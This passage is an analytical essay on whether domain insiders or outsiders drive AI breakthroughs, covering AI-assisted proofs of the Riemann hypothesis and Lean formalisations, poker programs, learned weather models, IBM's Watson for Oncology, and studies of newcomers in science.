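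√x × ln x ÷ 8π

once x is above 2,657. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the limit on the error is 1.1 million. The actual error is about 38,000.

Anthropic's model Claude had made progress on the zeros before it proved the hypothesis. A member of staff challenged it to prove the whole thing, and as Anthropic announced in August 2026, it found something else on the way. It raised the share of the zeros that mathematicians could prove to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Norman Levinson had reached a third in 1974, and the record of 41.6% dated from about 2020, a gain of some 0.18 points a year. By AI Impacts' formula the jump is

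25.6 ÷ 0.18 − 6 ≈ 136 years

This is far larger than any jump in speech, chess, Go or protein structure. That is in large part because earlier progress was so slow. For decades mathematicians had made only small gains with related methods, so any really new idea would have looked enormous. A larger share also doesn't necessarily bring a full proof closer. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than before.

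Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge is as clear an insider as anyone in this history. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes him as a serious number theorist and a Harvard junior fellow who now works at Anthropic. He had hoped to work on the problem since he was a student and had studied every tool that seemed likely to help.

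The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented around 1969 for a simpler version of the hypothesis, about equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial of degree D that is zero at least m times over at every solution. A polynomial cannot have more than D zeros, counting repeats, so the number of solutions N satisfies

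N ≤ D ÷ m

If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each solution is a zero repeated 10 times, there are at most 100 solutions. The repetition makes the method powerful. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knew how to do the equivalent with whole numbers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain had √X steps, or 1,000 steps for a million numbers. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also says he had little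 mastery of some of the mathematics in the later part of the argument, so even he was something of an outsider there.

Alpöge's timeline runs for 41 days, starting on 6 October with an argument by OpenAI's model that he recognised as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. Hundreds of other people saw the same release, but he could use the argument because he knew the field.

When the member of staff gave Claude the problem earlier in the year, it produced a valuable by-product but no proof. It succeeded in the autumn with guidance from Alpöge, a number theorist. This is only weak evidence that the insider's guidance mattered, because OpenAI's argument had become available by then and the model had probably improved. A later model might need much less guidance for a problem of this kind.

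We can't directly measure how big a jump the final proof was, but forecasts give some idea. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently expected a solution around 2035, and as late as July their estimate was in the 2040s, though Mowshowitz notes that many of them do not keep their numbers up to date. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had guessed 2050 for a proof with AI's help. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had been working on a different proof without AI, may have been closer than any of them assumed. He had a draft of about 900 pages when Alpöge made his announcement, though by his own account it still has serious problems.

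### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

Between August and October 2026, AI systems translated two proofs into Lean. A general model translated Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. A company devoted to mathematics used AI to translate the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written that proof in some 15,000 pages.

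| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Axiom |
| AI system | Dozens of agents running a general-purpose Claude model | Dozens of agents in Axiom's own proving system |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |
| People | One researcher in charge | 31 named contributors |
| Mathematical direction | A published proof to follow and a few short instructions | A plan with 108 milestones, and help from group theorists |

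Tianyi Peng, who ran the Fermat project, specialises in tools for formalising mathematics, and he left the number theory to Claude. His instructions, according to Anthropic, included "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". But the general model did not succeed with general tools alone. In the first attempts, which supplied only about 7% of the final proof, the agents lost track of what they had proved and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had built with colleagues at Columbia University's DAPLab and other collaborators (DAPLab, 2026). It maps which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what needs proving next, and it lets agents search for results that others have already proved.

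Buzzard had a grant of £1 million over five years to formalise much of the same theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026) he congratulates Anthropic but says the work adds "essentially nothing" to mathematics, because it faithfully follows the early literature. Claude's argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and four mathematicians had already formalised the smaller ones. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic's 11 days of work cost more than his five-year project, and he still plans to write a guide to the modern proof for human readers.

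Axiom's job was harder in one respect because the literature it followed contained mistakes. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned a step in a 1986 paper. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives a specific group for which that step fails. Axiom then worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, to repair the gap with a new theorem based on ideas Solomon had published in 1976. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists only 8 of the 31 contributors as mathematical, and most of the rest were engineers.

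The table does not show that a general model needs one person where a specialised system needs 31, because neither company has run its system on the other's theorem. The classification fills many more pages than the proof of Fermat's theorem, and Peng could rely on arguments that number theorists had been checking for thirty years.

A better comparison for Axiom is a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which was formalising the same classification with its own AI system. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the team had finished four important theorems after seven months, including one that had taken 15 people six years to formalise by hand. Zhou Yuan, a mathematician on the team, said in early September that the full classification was still a very long way off, but Axiom announced it less than eight weeks later.

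### Who is an outsider when one model works on everything?

Feng-hsiung Hsu knew almost nothing about chess when he designed his first chip, and could fairly be called an outsider. The word fits a general language model badly, because its training data include textbooks and research papers from nearly every branch of mathematics. The model therefore has much of the specialists' knowledge in each branch, though its makers did not have to know this material or decide to include it. The company may be new to many domains, but its record in any one of them is a poor guide to what its model can do there.

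The person using the model may also know little about the subject. Dmitriy Traytel, a computer scientist who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, asked Claude to formalise an existing theorem about beating the stock market. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) calls himself "quite clueless about financial mathematics". He mostly encouraged Claude to keep going, and after three weeks he had a finished proof of over 100,000 lines. Like Peng, though, he knew proof assistants very well, so he was an outsider to the theorem but not to the method of checking it.

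### What mathematicians still supplied

Mathematicians chose the problems. Even OpenAI's 4,000 problems were questions people had thought worth asking, and Alpöge praised the taste of those at OpenAI who picked some of them.

A Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, and mistakes in that statement can be easy to miss. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because number theorists had already put a careful version into Mathlib. The classification was harder to check because Mathlib lacked most of the groups on the list. Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who had read through all the definitions for the rarest groups. He thought the best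 evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom had proved the theorem with them.

Lastly, Lean's users checked the proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified Alpöge's proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled it, and two programs confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, used Claude to run these tests, but the checkers are ordinary programs. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote con-leche while on leave that summer and autumn, after AI models had become good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel (*Riemann con leche*, Breitner, 2026).

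Some of these specialists worry about the pace. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new systems but think rushing to formalise everything would probably do "lasting damage". A library that thousands of later proofs will use needs well-chosen definitions, but a proof can pass every check without them. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem is over five times the size of Mathlib, and little of it is in a form suitable for Mathlib.

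### The four questions

| Question | DeepMind's provers, 2024 | General models at the Olympiad, 2025 | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | Finite simple groups, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the lead people insiders? | Mostly not. They came from research on games and translation. | Luong was by then. Wei was not. | Yes. Alpöge is a number theorist. | Peng was in formalisation, but not in number theory. | Partly. Mathematicians and engineers worked together and consulted group theorists. |
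| Was the organisation an insider? | Only recently | DeepMind was. OpenAI had some experience. | No, but it employed mathematicians. | No | Yes, though the company was new |
| Was the method general? | Partly. AlphaProof reused AlphaZero's method. | Yes | Yes | The model was. Prove2Me was not. | Only within mathematics |
| How much domain knowledge did people build in? | A moderate amount: formal languages and rules of geometry | Very little | Little in the model. Alpöge supplied a guiding idea. | Little beyond Mathlib and a published proof to follow | A detailed plan drawn from 139 books and papers |

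## Poker, weather and cancer care: specialists who won and outsiders who failed

People write about speech recognition, translation, chess, Go, protein structure and mathematics because AI succeeded in them. A list of successes can make outsiders look better than they are, because it leaves out failed attempts. Suppose outsiders made six of ten famous advances in 600 attempts, and insiders made the other four in 40. Outsiders would have succeeded in 1% of their attempts and insiders in 10%.

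Most failures go unrecorded because companies rarely announce that they have given up on a problem, but some are public. Microsoft and Tencent, for example, entered CASP14 and scored far below AlphaFold 2.

Fame also distorts the list of winners, because a laboratory that beats the experts at its first attempt makes a better story than a university group that succeeds after twenty years of work. A forecaster who only wants to know who will make the next jump could ignore the failures and use the outsiders' share of past jumps as a reasonable first guess. But that share has to be calculated from all the jumps, including the ones that few people outside the field heard about.

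The three cases below are hand-picked too. They can show that a rule has exceptions, but not how common the exceptions are.

### Poker: how counterfactual regret works

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two hidden cards and bet as five shared cards appear. With over 10^160 decision points, the game is comparable in size to Go. Chess and Go programs can see the whole position, but a poker program has to allow for every hand its opponent might hold. It also has to avoid revealing its own hand through its bets. If it bets only with strong cards, opponents will soon fold whenever it bets.

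The program therefore has to work out how often to bluff. Researchers look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, begin with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a game. You play rock against paper and lose a dollar. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won a dollar, so your *regret* is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. You then choose your next move at random, using the total regrets so far:

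probability of a move = its positive regret ÷ the sum of all positive regrets

| Game | Total regret: rock, paper, scissors | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Your rock loses to paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Your scissors lose to rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |

If both players follow this rule, their average probabilities approach the equilibrium of one-third for each move. Two game theorists, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, introduced the rule in 2000.

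Poker has too many possible strategies for a program to keep a regret for each. In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that a program can instead keep separate regret totals for each decision. If the average regret at every decision shrinks to zero, so does the average regret for the whole game. Each decision's regret is called *counterfactual* because the program weights it by the chance that the cards and the opponent would lead to that decision if the player were trying to reach it.

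A three-card game called Kuhn poker shows the calculation. Each player puts in one chip and receives a jack, a queen or a king. You hold the queen and have passed, and your opponent bets one more chip. Suppose the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack two-thirds of the time:

| Opponent's card | Chance of this card and a bet | If you call | If you fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | ½ × 1 = 1/2 | −2 | −1 |
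| Jack | ½ × 2/3 = 1/3 | +2 | −1 |
| Weighted total | | −1/3 | −5/6 |

If you have been calling half the time, your weighted result is halfway between the two totals, at −7/12. Your regret is +1/4 for calling and −1/4 for folding, so you call more often. Bluffing now costs your opponent money, so the opponent begins to regret it and bluffs less. When the opponent bluffs with one jack in three, your totals for calling and folding are both −2/3, so you no longer have a reason to change.

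### DeepStack and Libratus

Zinkevich and Michael Bowling worked at the University of Alberta, where researchers had been writing poker programs since the 1990s. Alberta's Polaris program beat a team of professionals in 2008 at limit hold'em, a simpler game with fixed bets. Another Alberta program, Cepheus, essentially solved that game in 2015. Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon had been publishing on poker for over a decade. He and his student Noam Brown wrote the programs that won the annual computer poker contest in 2014 and 2016.

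No-limit hold'em was still too large for this method. Programs treated similar hands and similar bets as identical, which reduced the 10^160 situations to about 10^14 but discarded a lot of detail. Carnegie Mellon's Claudico lost to four professionals in 2015.

Both groups then independently developed similar methods, which wait until play reaches a situation and then solve that part of the game in more detail. Alberta's DeepStack does this at every decision, using a neural network to estimate the value of each possible hand a few moves ahead. Carnegie Mellon's Libratus worked out a rough strategy for the whole game beforehand and refined it during the later betting rounds. Each night it also calculated replies to the bet sizes the professionals had been using most.

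Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and professionals consider a margin of 50 sizable.

| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November–December 2016 | January 2017 |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | Four leading specialists in this form of poker |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
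| Margin | 492 | 147 |
| Significance | Over 4 standard deviations from zero | P = 0.0002 |

DeepStack won by more, but its opponents were weaker. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, point out that those opponents did not specialise in this game and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs. As rivals, the two had an interest in saying so, but the Alberta team's own figures give them some support. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that only 11 of the 33 players finished their 3,000 hands. After a correction for luck, DeepStack's margin over those 11 was 394, and its win was statistically significant against ten of them.

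Claudico had lost by 91, so Carnegie Mellon's result against specialists improved by 238 in under two years. That was very fast, but AI Impacts' formula requires a trend, and there are too few earlier matches to estimate one.

### Can specialists invent a general method?

Poker suggests that specialists can succeed with general methods. Zinkevich and colleagues state their method for any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and players remember what they have seen, and they use poker only as a demonstration. Brown and Sandholm write that the techniques in their poker program, Libratus, use no expert knowledge of poker. This slightly overstates the case, because they chose most of its bet sizes by studying earlier poker programs.

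The specialists' experience probably helped them see what a general method lacked. AlphaZero's kind of search is designed for games where both players can see the whole position, and poker researchers had spent years on games where they can't. Martin Schmid, one of DeepStack's two lead authors, later led work on a program that combines this kind of search with methods from poker research. *Student of Games* (2021) reports that this single algorithm plays chess, Go, poker and the detective game Scotland Yard well.

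Counterfactual regret has limits, however. Brown explains in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that an opponent in Texas hold'em can hold only 1,326 pairs of cards. In the board game Stratego, a player hides 40 pieces, the number of arrangements is astronomical, and the poker methods stop working. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of deep reinforcement learning in over 7,000 training runs on five games. Versions based on counterfactual regret did no better than generic methods unrelated to poker. The games had to be small enough to measure each strategy's weaknesses exactly, so the result may not apply to full no-limit hold'em.

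Brown moved to more general work. Poker had taught him how much a program gains from extra computation before it acts. He worked on Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, and then joined OpenAI, where he helped develop o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. By September 2026 he was working on large teams of AI agents. Patel (2026) interviewed him for *Noam Brown* a week after OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. A list of poker experts made in 2017 would have included Brown, but it would not have shown that he would later help produce large advances in mathematics.

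Specialised programs still led in poker in May 2026, according to Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*. They tested general models against GTO Wizard, a leading poker program built on the same game theory, first unaided and then with detailed rules that experienced players had written:

| Program | Loss unaided | Loss with experts' rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 87 |
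| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 80 |
| Slumbot, an older poker program | 194 | Not tested |

The rules cover about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand, and they cut the models' losses by roughly half or more. Newer models may need less help, but in this case domain knowledge made up for much of what a general model lacked.

### Weather: outsiders learn from the specialists' data

For decades forecasters have divided the atmosphere into a grid and used supercomputers to solve the equations of physics on it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran what most meteorologists considered the best global model. A learned model skips the equations. A neural network takes in the current state of the atmosphere and puts out the state six hours later:

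next state = f(current state)

Feeding each result back in 40 times gives a ten-day forecast. Two of the Centre's scientists, Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer, explored learned forecasting in 2018, but other people took it much further in 2022:

| Model | Builder | Result against the Centre's physical model |
|---|---|---|
| Keisler's network, February | Ryan Keisler, a physicist working alone | Comparable on a coarse grid |
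| FourCastNet, February | NVIDIA and research partners | Close at short range, but error 39% higher at five days |
| Pangu-Weather, November | Huawei | Error 11% lower at five days |
| GraphCast, December | Google DeepMind | More accurate on about 90% of 1,380 measures |

The five-day figures come from Huawei's tests and concern the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up. Keisler's comparison favoured his network, which started from a reconstruction of the weather that forecasters don't have in time. But he argued in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) that such a system could in principle beat physical models by learning effects that their equations capture badly, and Huawei and DeepMind beat those models within the year.

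Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report in *GraphCast* that their model produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. The team included Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on neural translation and AlphaFold. It also included people who had worked on DeepMind's short-range rain forecasts, so the company was not entirely new to weather.

All four models learned from ERA5, the Centre's reconstruction of past weather. The Centre produces it by running a physical model over the historical period and repeatedly correcting it to fit observations. The networks contain no equations of motion, but they learned from data that those equations had helped to create, much as SimpleFold learned from protein structures predicted by other programs. *AIFS* (2024), the Centre's description of its own learned system, notes that the newcomers' models also relied on physical forecasting systems for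 their starting conditions. Without the Centre's work, they would have had much poorer data and no ready way to begin a forecast.

The Centre built its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) soon afterwards. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of learned models during the South Asian monsoon, describes AIFS as similar in design to GraphCast and trained first on ERA5, then on the Centre's own more recent operational data. AIFS went into daily operation on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it beat the physical model for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths. In July the Centre added an ensemble of 51 forecasts, which shows the range of likely outcomes. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts AIFS's energy use at about a thousandth of a conventional system's.

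The specialists took a little over two years to turn the outsiders' method into a public service, and the Centre still runs its old model alongside the new one. DeepMind, which had moved on from chess, kept working on weather. Its GenCast model, published in December 2024, beat the Centre's physical ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures.

In 2026 most of the leading systems are learned, and both weather services and technology companies build them, though no single official ranking covers them all. The Centre's specialists have extended AIFS to the sea, using a method that outsiders had proved. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports about 10% less error in wave height than the Centre's physical wave model, or roughly one extra day of useful forecast. Atmospheric forecasts had been gaining about a day per decade, so if wave forecasts improved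 at the same pace, this gain is worth some ten years of progress.

### Cancer care: no score to learn from

IBM's Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions at the quiz show in 2011. It searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each and answered if its confidence was high enough. IBM then promoted Watson as a system that could recommend treatments based on medical literature and patients' records. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston said it would use Watson in its mission to eradicate cancer.

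MD Anderson spent about $62 million on the project and shelved it without using it to treat patients. University of Texas auditors criticised the contracts and spending but said they were giving no opinion on the technology.

IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It seemed to do well at first, and according to Cancer Health, studies presented at a major cancer conference in 2017 astounded researchers. Such studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. In a well-known one from India, it agreed with them on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But agreement doesn't show that patients lived longer, and a system that always agreed with doctors would add nothing to their decisions.

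In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson. Healthcare Dive identifies the documents as slides that Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented a year earlier. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the slides attributed the errors to training on a few invented cases instead of real patients' records, and on a few specialists' preferences instead of treatment guidelines.

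IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was not "an accurate or timely representation", and it maintained that the advice drew on real patient data. STAT found no sign that the advice had harmed a patient. By IBM's count, 230 hospitals were using the product (Advisory Board, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, 2018). IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

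Invented cases can be useful training data. Alberta trained DeepStack on about 11 million random poker situations, and this worked because a program could calculate the right values for each one. IBM had only a doctor's opinion for each invented cancer patient, so Watson could at best learn to imitate the doctors who supplied the answers, however many cases IBM added.

Real records would have helped, but they don't show how a patient would have fared on a different treatment, whereas a poker program can calculate what it would have won with a different bet. Hospitals also often wait years to learn how a patient fared on the treatment she did receive. And doctors choose treatments according to how ill people are, so a drug they reserve for the sickest patients may look harmful in the records. Randomised trials solve this last problem, but each one compares only a few treatments.

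Watson's failure is weaker evidence against outsiders than it first appears, because the lack of a clear measure of success explains it better than IBM's inexperience in cancer care does. Some of the world's most respected cancer specialists helped IBM train the system. Specialists working alone had no clearer measure to learn from, and no hospital produced a decisive system in those years either.

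### The four questions

| Question | DeepStack and Libratus, 2016–2017 | First learned weather models, 2022 | AIFS, 2025 | Watson for Oncology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the lead people insiders? | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | IBM's engineers were not. The doctors who trained it were. |
| Was the organisation an insider? | Yes | No, though DeepMind had worked on rain forecasts | Yes | No. Its partner hospital was. |
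| Was the method general? | Yes, for two-player games with hidden information | Yes | Yes | The quiz program's was, at least partly. The training was specific to cancer. |
| How much domain knowledge did people build in? | Little beyond the rules | Little directly, but ERA5 contains a great deal | The same | A great deal, in the form of specialists' opinions |

### What a fair sample would contain

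A fair sample would start from a list of everyone who seriously attempted a problem, made before anyone knew the results. It would include teams that gave up, and problems such as cancer treatment on which nobody made a decisive advance. If researchers leave those problems out, they study only domains with clear scores and plentiful data, where general methods are bound to look good.

For every entrant, the list would record the answers to the four questions, along with budget, staff and compute. Otherwise a comparison of outsiders with insiders may really be a comparison of rich companies with university groups. The list would also need a fixed rule for what counts as one attempt. DeepMind abandoned its first methods for predicting protein structures before it found one that worked, which could count as one success or as several failures and a success.

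Public contests come closest to this, and studies of prize contests use their lists of entrants. The annual poker contest, CASP and the translation contest all record who lost. But contests miss a lot. IBM's speech group stayed out of ARPA's comparison, the decisive poker matches took place outside the annual contest, and Watson for Oncology never entered a contest. Researchers would have to find such projects through grant records, company announcements and interviews, and would still miss those that companies kept secret.

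## The cases compared with larger studies of newcomers in science

The table below has a row for each advance that brought a new kind of system to its domain. Few of these were jumps in the strict sense, and only Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function, which the table counts with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, clearly passed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The table omits HiTech and Watson for Oncology because they lost or failed, and AlphaGo Zero, KataGo and AIFS because they refined a method that already has a row. In the first two columns, "partly" means that insiders and newcomers shared the lead, or that someone was nearly an insider.

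| Advance | Lead people insiders? | Organisation an insider? | General method? | Domain knowledge built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: hidden Markov models, 1970s | No | Partly | Yes | Some |
| Speech: deep networks, 2009–2012 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Some |
| Images: AlexNet, 2012 | Partly | No | Yes | Some |
| Translation: Candide, from the late 1980s | No | Partly | Yes | Little |
| Translation: neural networks, 2013–2016 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Little |
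| Translation: chat models, from 2024 | No | Partly | Yes | Little |
| Chess: Deep Blue, 1997 | Yes | Partly | Partly | A lot |
| Chess: AlphaZero, 2017 | Partly | No | Yes | Little |
| Chess: Stockfish with NNUE, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Some |
| Go: Monte Carlo tree search, 2006–2007 | No | No | Yes | Little |
| Go: AlphaGo, 2015–2016 | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Proteins: co-evolution and Jinbo Xu's networks, 2011–2016 | Yes | Yes | Partly | A lot |
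| Proteins: AlphaFold, 2018 | No | No | Partly | A lot |
| Proteins: AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Some |
| Poker: DeepStack and Libratus, 2016–2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Weather: learned models, 2022 | No | No | Yes | Little |
| Mathematics: DeepMind's provers, 2024 | No | Partly | Partly | Some |
| Mathematics: general models at the Olympiad, 2025 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Little |
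| Mathematics: Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Little |
| Mathematics: Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | Little |
| Mathematics: finite simple groups in Lean, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | A lot |

### Reading the columns

The method was general in 13 of the 21 rows and partly general in the other eight, but the losers mostly used general methods too. HiTech searched a tree of moves just as ChipTest did, AlphaFold's closest rivals in 2018 had neural networks, and Stockfish relied on massive search when it lost to AlphaZero. A general method has been close to a requirement for competing, so having one does little to distinguish winners from losers.

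Organisations were more often new to the field than experienced in it. Of the 21 cases, eight had a newcomer, nine were in between, and four had a clear insider: Stockfish's volunteers, the university protein groups, the two poker universities and Axiom. The people leading the work had more experience than the organisations. Veterans or near-veterans led six of the advances and shared the lead in eight more, for a total of 14.

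Only four rows of the table combine an organisation new to the domain, a veteran and a general method: AlphaGo, AlexNet, AlphaZero and the Riemann hypothesis. Counting organisations that were partly new adds deep networks for speech, neural translation and the 2025 Olympiad, which brings the total to seven rows, or a third of the table.

Newcomers' systems contained little domain knowledge in four of seven rows, compared with two of six for insiders. Sutton's argument would predict a difference in this direction if specialists cling to what they know. But the numbers are so small that rescoring a row or two would remove the difference.

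### Rows that could go the other way

Several scores in the column for lead people are debatable. Veterans were among the leaders in 14 of the 21 cases, but a strict reader could remove five of those, leaving nine. Hinton had spent decades on neural networks but was not a computer vision researcher by profession. AlphaZero's lead researcher came from Go, and Jumper had simulated how proteins fold but had not predicted their final shapes. Luong became an insider in Olympiad mathematics only through work on the previous year's provers, and Peng left the number theory of Fermat's theorem to Claude.

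A generous count could instead add three cases, making 17 of 21. Three early members of IBM's speech group had worked on speech before, Coulom came to Go from computer chess, and some of DeepMind's weather team had already forecast rain. We therefore can't tell from the record whether veterans helped lead most of these advances, though they have a large share even by the strict count.

The organisation column changes less when we reclassify cases. If we credit Deep Blue to Carnegie Mellon and count DeepMind as an insider by 2020, since it had already won CASP once, the number of clear insiders rises from four to six. If we instead count Axiom as a newcomer because the company was young, the number falls from four to three.

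The cases in the table are also not fully independent, because DeepMind had a part in at least seven of them. Without those, veterans were among the leaders in 10 of 14, about the same share as before. The table also leaves out failed attempts, which is a more serious problem. Most people working on speech or proteins at any time were specialists, so even being among the leaders in two-thirds of the successes could be less than their share of the effort. Larger studies of science can partly fill this gap.

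### Problems that had defeated the specialists

InnoCentive is a website where companies post research problems and offer prizes for solutions. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) examined 166 problems from 26 companies. The companies' own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of them. More than 14,000 people opened at least one problem, and 993 sent in a solution. The companies accepted solutions from 59 people to 49 of the problems.

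Jeppesen and Lakhani asked everyone who submitted a solution how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. If that rate holds across the whole scale, a solver at 7 had odds about 22% higher than one at 1 (1.033⁶ ≈ 1.22).

The effect is small and the evidence for it is weak. Only 320 people gave complete answers, and just 39 of them had won. The 3.3% figure is significant only at the 10% level, and leaving out people who had worked in teams weakened the result further. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect success to fall again at greater distances, but the solvers chose their own problems, and people who thought a problem was far beyond them probably never entered.

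The winners were hardly amateurs either. About two-thirds of the solvers had doctorates, and nearly three-quarters of the winners based their answers at least partly on an existing solution, their own or someone else's. In one case, a company could not work out what an odd finding meant for the safety of a substance, even after consulting toxicologists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods that were routine in her field. Feng-hsiung Hsu's chess chip was a similar case.

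Popular accounts tend to blur this distinction. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* counts people as outsiders if they come from another discipline, work outside established institutions or are early in their careers. That definition includes Einstein and Heisenberg, both trained physicists working on physics. It would also include nearly every graduate student in the table, even Campbell, who had been writing chess programs for years.

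Outsiders might succeed because of the tools they bring or because they don't know what the field assumes. These explanations are hard to separate in people, but D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, tested ignorance on its own in small language models. They removed everything they could find about a topic, such as vaccination or dental hygiene, from the text used to train one kind of model, and made another kind forget the topic through further training. They then had both kinds propose solutions to problems on that topic.

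The ignorant models' ideas scored higher for novelty and usefulness than those of ordinary models of the same size, and a larger, well-informed model improved the ideas further. The researchers had to instruct the larger model to keep the original idea, because otherwise it returned to a conventional one. The experiment covered only four topics, and high creativity scores do not show that an idea works. Still, it suggests that ignorance can help at the start of a project if someone who knows the subject takes over later.

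### What keeps newcomers out

Outsiders who might have succeeded may never enter a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied this through the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. They matched the narrow subfields in which each had worked with similar subfields whose eminent scientist was still alive, and compared how the number of papers changed after the death. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the general growth of publishing.

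Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Heavily cited work grew the most, with an estimated rise of 38% in papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% and no increase in the least-cited quarter.

The extra papers came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Most of these people were established scientists from neighbouring areas, who worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on literature from outside it.

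The stars had not been shutting newcomers out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award US government health grants, and another three edited journals. But more newcomers arrived when the star had been especially prominent, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure deters people. They also found weaker growth where the star's collaborators could control funding or publication.

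They warn against applying these results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and AI may be such a field because much of its research comes from large companies. If outsiders are similarly put off entering AI research, the table understates what they can do, since it includes only those who entered anyway.

### The cost of moving

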